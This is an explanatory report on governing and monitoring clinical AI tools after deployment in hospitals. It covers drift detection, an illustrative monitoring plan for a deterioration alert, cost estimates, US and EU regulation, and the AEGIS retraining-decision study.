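A monitoring result protects patients only if someone sees it and has the authority to act. Many hospitals have not decided who that person is. In an interview for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first fix was a check at least once a year. Most institutions in that study still used ad hoc methods. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, in 2024 58.1% of hospitals in a national US sample monitored AI tools after launch, and most of those had no continuous drift detection.

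### Stanford's framework

Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe the framework that Stanford Health Care uses to decide when to update, modify or withdraw a tool. It has three parts:

- System integrity is whether the software runs without errors, and whether changes to other computer systems have affected it.
- Performance is whether its output stays accurate as care and data change.
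- Impact is whether it still benefits clinicians and patients.

For each part, a monitoring plan names a metric, a review time, a person who must act and the action to take. A tool can pass one part and fail another. For example, the Duke alert was running, but nurses mostly ignored it and it had no visible effect on deaths.

One person can rarely cover the clinical, data science and IT work a model requires. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that some organisations make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) also recommends that a separate team oversee the people who run the tool, and that hospitals reassign responsibility when staff change jobs.

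### A sample plan for a deterioration alert

This invented plan is for the hospital in the earlier examples, which has 10,000 admissions a year. Of these, 500 involve an unplanned move to intensive care or a death on the ward. The safeguard issues 1,350 alerts a year, or 3.7 a day, and 400 of them are true.

| Part | Metric and review | Who acts | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Scores and main inputs, checked continuously by software | IT lead | No scores for an hour, or a main input missing for everyone | Pause |
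| Integrity | Number of alerts, daily | IT lead | 12 or more in a day, or none for two days | Investigate |
| Performance | NNE, monthly | Data scientist | Above 5 | Investigate |
| Performance | Sensitivity, quarterly | Data scientist | Below 70% | Investigate |
| Performance | Observed-to-expected ratio, quarterly | Data scientist | Below 0.8 or above 1.25, twice in a row | Recalibrate, after ruling out data faults and effects of treatment |
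| Impact | Share of alerts that call for new care, from a blinded review of 100 alerts every six months | Clinical lead | Below 5%, twice in a row | Retire |
| Impact | Serious harm traced to a fault in the alert, on report | Clinical lead | One case | Pause until repaired |

Random variation alone would cross the NNE limit, or either daily alert limit, no more than about once every five years. The plan counts alerts because their number can double while the population stability index stays far below 0.25, the trigger that *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* suggests.

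Under the 5% limit, Michigan would have retired the first Epic Sepsis Model, because a prompt could have sped up treatment in only 2.6% of flagged hospitalisations. Before retiring an alert, a hospital should use the silent-mode test described earlier to check whether clinicians act early because they learned to from the alert.

Pausing an alert is not always the safe choice, because each day without this one removes 1.1 true warnings along with 2.6 false alarms. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) recommends escalating from pausing a model to recalibrating it and then to retiring it. A pause makes sense when an input has disappeared, but a model that overestimates everyone's risk can stay on while analysts correct it, because it still ranks patients correctly.

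Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to plan a substitute workflow before launch. Here, nurses would calculate the National Early Warning Score every four hours and call the rapid response team for a score of 7 or more. They would not call again for the same patient within six hours unless the score rose. Staff would see a notice that the alert is off, so that they don't take the absence of alerts as reassurance. When the alert is back on, the IT lead would run it on the stored records, and a nurse would check any patient it flags. Wards need to rehearse this routine, because nurses who rely on the alert may be out of practice. If a recent update caused the fault, rolling back to the previous version may be quicker.

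### Detecting safety events that involve AI

Hospitals also learn about failures from safety reports, but these often don't mention AI. Patients and relatives are often the first to notice harm, but Joyce and colleagues point out that most clinical AI is invisible to them. Clinicians may not know AI is being used either, and software updates can change a tool's risks without their noticing.

Duke Health has added an AI flag to the form that staff already use for safety events. When someone flags an event, the usual investigation also includes a clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team, and the tool's clinical and technical owners. The reviewer records the severity, cause and correction of each event, including near misses. Serious events go to senior AI governance staff. A separate log collects complaints about usability, fairness and workflow, and dashboards show the number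 of events by tool and location.

This adds little work for the person filing the report, but it works only if that person suspects the AI. A nurse whose patient collapsed without an alert may have no reason to tick the box. A hospital can find more of these cases by checking the patient's scores whenever it reviews an unplanned transfer to intensive care. A rise in flagged events doesn't necessarily mean that safety has declined, since staff may be reporting more. Economou works for the Duke programme, and the paper does not report how many problems the flag has uncovered.

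### What monitoring costs

IHI warns that most health systems don't have the staff or funding for comprehensive monitoring. Public cost figures are hard to find, but the examples in earlier sections allow a rough estimate of staff time. Mayo Clinic's checks took five to ten minutes twice a week when nothing was wrong, or 9 to 17 hours a year. At the pace assumed earlier, the sample plan's two blinded reviews would add 67 hours, bringing the total to about 80 hours a year for one tool, not counting time spent investigating or repairing faults.

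At that rate, 70 tools would take 5,600 hours a year, or about three full-time jobs. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost $560,000. If only the ten riskiest tools had blinded reviews and the others had checks like Mayo's, the total would fall to about 1,600 hours, less than one full-time job.

Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. It used to track them in spreadsheets and Word documents. Vendors supplied performance reports, but each covered a single feature, so Inova couldn't easily compare them. It then spent about ten months developing a central platform with the company Signal 1. At first, staff chose the data connections and measures for each tool separately, which was slow, so Inova and Signal 1 prepared standard sets of measures for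 different kinds of AI. Jon McManus, Inova's chief data and AI officer, says these cover about 95% of what a typical tool needs. Adding tools to the monitoring part of the platform took roughly six to eight weeks.

Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 live uses of AI, about a third of them developed in-house. Its assurance lab, which is independent of the teams that build the tools, tests higher-risk tools before launch and monitors them afterwards. For each tool, staff may have to map the workflow, design an evaluation and set up monitoring. Mount Sinai is testing whether Signal 1's platform can do this at least as well with less staff time, starting with four very different technologies. Inova helped develop the platform, and Mount Sinai was only six weeks into its project when TechTarget interviewed them, so neither account shows that the platform saves money or catches more failures.

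### Platforms, vendors, registries and small hospitals

| Approach | Main advantage | What it can miss | Use for a small hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central platform | Shows every tool, its owner and its measures in one place | Outcomes that nobody collects | May cost too much for a few tools |
| Vendor monitoring | The vendor knows the model and may see data from many sites | Local workflow, and results the vendor would rather not publicise | Often the only affordable option |
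| Shared registry | Pools enough cases to measure rare outcomes | Faults at a single hospital | Provides results it could not produce alone |
| Risk-based review | Directs staff time to the most dangerous tools | Harm from tools wrongly classed as low-risk | Keeps the work manageable |

A registry helps small hospitals most in measuring sensitivity. If a hospital has 20 cases a year and its safeguard catches 80% of them, the standard error of its yearly sensitivity estimate is 9 percentage points. If 25 such hospitals pool their cases, the standard error falls to 1.8 points. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that automatically collects outcome data on certain AI tools and reports back to each participant. But if one hospital's laboratory renames a test, the pooled average will hardly change, so each hospital still has to check its own inputs.

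A hospital also has work to do when the vendor monitors a tool. Joyce and colleagues recommend that every purchased tool have a technical owner on the hospital's staff, and that hospitals require vendors to highlight version changes that could affect safety. A small hospital without a data scientist could assign these tasks to its IT staff, count alerts itself, and rely on a registry or an academic partner to check accuracy. If it can't arrange that, it has good reason not to install a high-risk tool. Joyce and colleagues fear an "AI divide" in which poorer communities go without AI, but an unmonitored tool could harm those communities too.

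### Binding rules and guidance

Most of the binding duties fall on the companies that make medical devices. This is the position in December 2026:

| Rule or document | Who it addresses | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US device law, enforced by the FDA | Makers | Yes |
| FDA guidance on predetermined change control plans | Makers | No |
| Guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI | Hospitals | No |
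| EU Medical Devices Regulation | Mainly makers | Yes |
| EU AI Act, post-market monitoring | Makers | Yes, but not yet in effect for medical devices |
| EU AI Act, duties of deployers | Hospitals and other users | Yes, but not yet in effect for medical devices |

#### The United States

The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device, including some decision support, while many administrative and note-writing tools fall outside its authority. A maker normally needs permission for a significant change to an authorised device. A predetermined change control plan lets it obtain that permission in advance, so changes within the approved plan need no further submission. The plan sets out the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. For a deterioration alert, a maker could propose to recalibrate the intercept every year and release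 the updated version only if sensitivity and the number of alerts stay within set limits.

The plans remove an obstacle to correcting drift, but makers aren't required to have one. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 943 events across 823 AI devices, which found that drift can't be reported to the FDA's adverse event database because it doesn't count as an adverse event. Voluntary guidance issued in 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI does count declining performance as a patient safety event. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and detect drift, but the request doesn't create any duties.

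US hospitals have general duties, such as meeting Medicare's quality requirements and following federal rules against discrimination. Joyce and colleagues ask policymakers to clarify how device rules apply to tools that hospitals build themselves. This matters for drift because a hospital may recalibrate its own model or adjust the output of a purchased one.

#### The European Union

The Medical Devices Regulation requires makers to monitor their devices after sale, and the AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Article 72 requires makers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Article 26 requires hospitals that use the system to follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation and keep its logs. Hospitals that have reason to think the system poses a risk must suspend its use and inform the maker and the authorities.

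A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

The AI Act allows changes that a maker has planned and documented in advance. However, Afdideh and colleagues note that the EU has no direct equivalent of the FDA's plans, and that it is unclear which other changes require a new assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that hospitals and makers explicitly divide the monitoring work in their contracts. This is sensible, because the maker usually can't see overrides or late diagnoses unless the hospital supplies the data.

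Outsiders may struggle even to find out which products use AI. A study reported by the Greek news site Newsbeast identified 386 AI products among 1,546 software entries in EUDAMED, the EU's device database. Only 28 of the 386 could be identified as AI from the database alone.

### Where the 9% figure comes from

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) examined public documents for 692 devices authorised from 1995 to 2023 and found that 9.0% of the documents contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. This matches the 9% figure that Dolin and colleagues cite for post-launch surveillance plans.

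This finding is narrower than the common version of it. A prospective study is only one form of surveillance, and a maker may monitor a device without mentioning it in the public summary. The 9% therefore measures what makers disclosed when they obtained authorisation, not how many devices are monitored in use. It is not comparable with the 58.1% of hospitals that reported monitoring their AI tools.

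### AEGIS: separate decisions for the new model and the old one

Researchers at Karolinska Institutet in Sweden designed AEGIS to turn such rules into explicit decisions. They published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. Each time a maker retrains a model, AEGIS applies one set of rules to the new version and another to the version already in use.

The new version receives one of four decisions. The limits here are the ones used in the sepsis test, and Afdideh and colleagues stress that they are only illustrative.

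| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 65%, or another safety limit broken |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 66%, specificity below 60%, or sensitivity more than 1.5 points below the first version's |
| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | Drift score between 0.30 and 0.70 |
| Approve | All checks passed |

The drift score appears to be the share of the 34 monitored inputs whose values have shifted significantly. A separate alarm warns that the version in use may be unsafe, either because its performance has fallen or because the drift score exceeds 0.90. The worst combination is a rejection with an alarm, because the current model may be unsafe and there is no acceptable replacement. The hospital would then need a fallback such as the one in the sample plan.

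#### Results for sepsis

The team ran 11 rounds of retraining on past intensive care records, some of which they deliberately altered.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Same hospital | 72–75% | 93% | Approve | No |
| 6 | A second hospital | 80.9% | 88.1% | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Clean, but training data included the second hospital | 70.2% | 95.0% | Clinical review | No |
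| 8 | 100 patients with distorted inputs | 69.7% | 95.6% | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Clean | 82.4% | 85.6% | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | 99.9% | Reject | Yes |

The test produced every decision, but the researchers had designed the altered rounds to do so. The test therefore shows that the rules work as written, but doesn't establish whether they are good rules. The AUROC stayed between 0.91 and 0.92 throughout, so a hospital tracking only AUROC would have missed the collapse in round 10.

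The results also show weaknesses in the approval rules. In round 8, a model was approved despite having slightly lower sensitivity than the one sent for clinical review in round 7, apparently because the comparison with the first version was waived when the alarm fired. In round 9, the approved model caught about seven more of every 100 sepsis patients than the model from round 5, but it also wrongly flagged 14.4% of patients without sepsis, up from 7.1%. This increase did not trigger a review because specificity could fall to 60% before one was required. A hospital would need to add a limit on the number of alerts.

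A more realistic test compared unaltered records from the two hospitals. With batches of 500 patients, the drift score passed 0.30 every time the patients came from the second hospital and never when they came from the first. With batches of 200, it detected the difference only 11% of the time. A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year would collect 500 patients in about 18 days, but one with 1,000 admissions would take six months. The difference between hospitals never raised the score above 0.90, so drift of that size would not set off the alarm by itself.

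#### Results for brain tumours

The second test used a model that outlines brain tumours on scans, and AEGIS could only approve or reject each version. It rejected the first two retrained versions because their outlines overlapped too little with the experts'. It approved the next five, two of them with an alarm, and rejected the final five because they were less accurate than the most recently approved version. The final five would all have passed the fixed safety limit, so comparing them with the last approved version prevented a gradual decline.

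The alarms were less convincing. In round 9, the alarm fired because the overlap score on new patients fell from 0.910 to 0.900, but with about 200 new patients per round, chance alone typically moves that difference by about 0.017. A maker using this rule would have to investigate many false alarms.

Neither test followed live patients or measured the staff time that AEGIS would require. The sepsis model used data from each patient's whole stay in intensive care, so it was not predicting the future. The drift score measures only inputs, one at a time, so it can't detect concept drift.

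### Would stricter duties improve care?

The case for stricter duties is that hospitals learn little about a tool's long-term value from its authorisation. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices had been tested on whether they improve patients' health. Evidence therefore has to come from use, but Stanford HAI reports that most AI systems deployed in radiology lack robust performance monitoring. Voluntary monitoring also puts careful makers at a disadvantage, because they pay to find faults in their tools and their competitors don't have to.

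New duties could produce paperwork without improving care. A hospital can satisfy a rule on human oversight by naming a clinician who has no time to check anything. Duke Health's *Comment* reports that meaningful oversight requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. Reviewing old alerts also takes nurses away from patients, and a small hospital may give up a useful tool because it can't afford the reporting. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, from the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, warns that poor regulation could delay lifesaving products, but it also argues that review before sale is insufficient for AI and proposes targeted, low-cost surveillance afterwards.

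The objection is strongest against uniform duties. If regulators required every hospital to prove its safeguard's sensitivity each year, a hospital with 20 cases could easily report a figure 17 percentage points too high or too low. The same rule would make more sense for makers, who could pool cases from all their customers. Hospitals are better placed to name an owner for each tool, check its inputs, report version problems and keep a fallback ready. These duties cost far less than measuring outcomes, and a hospital needs them whenever a tool fails, even if the maker monitors it well.
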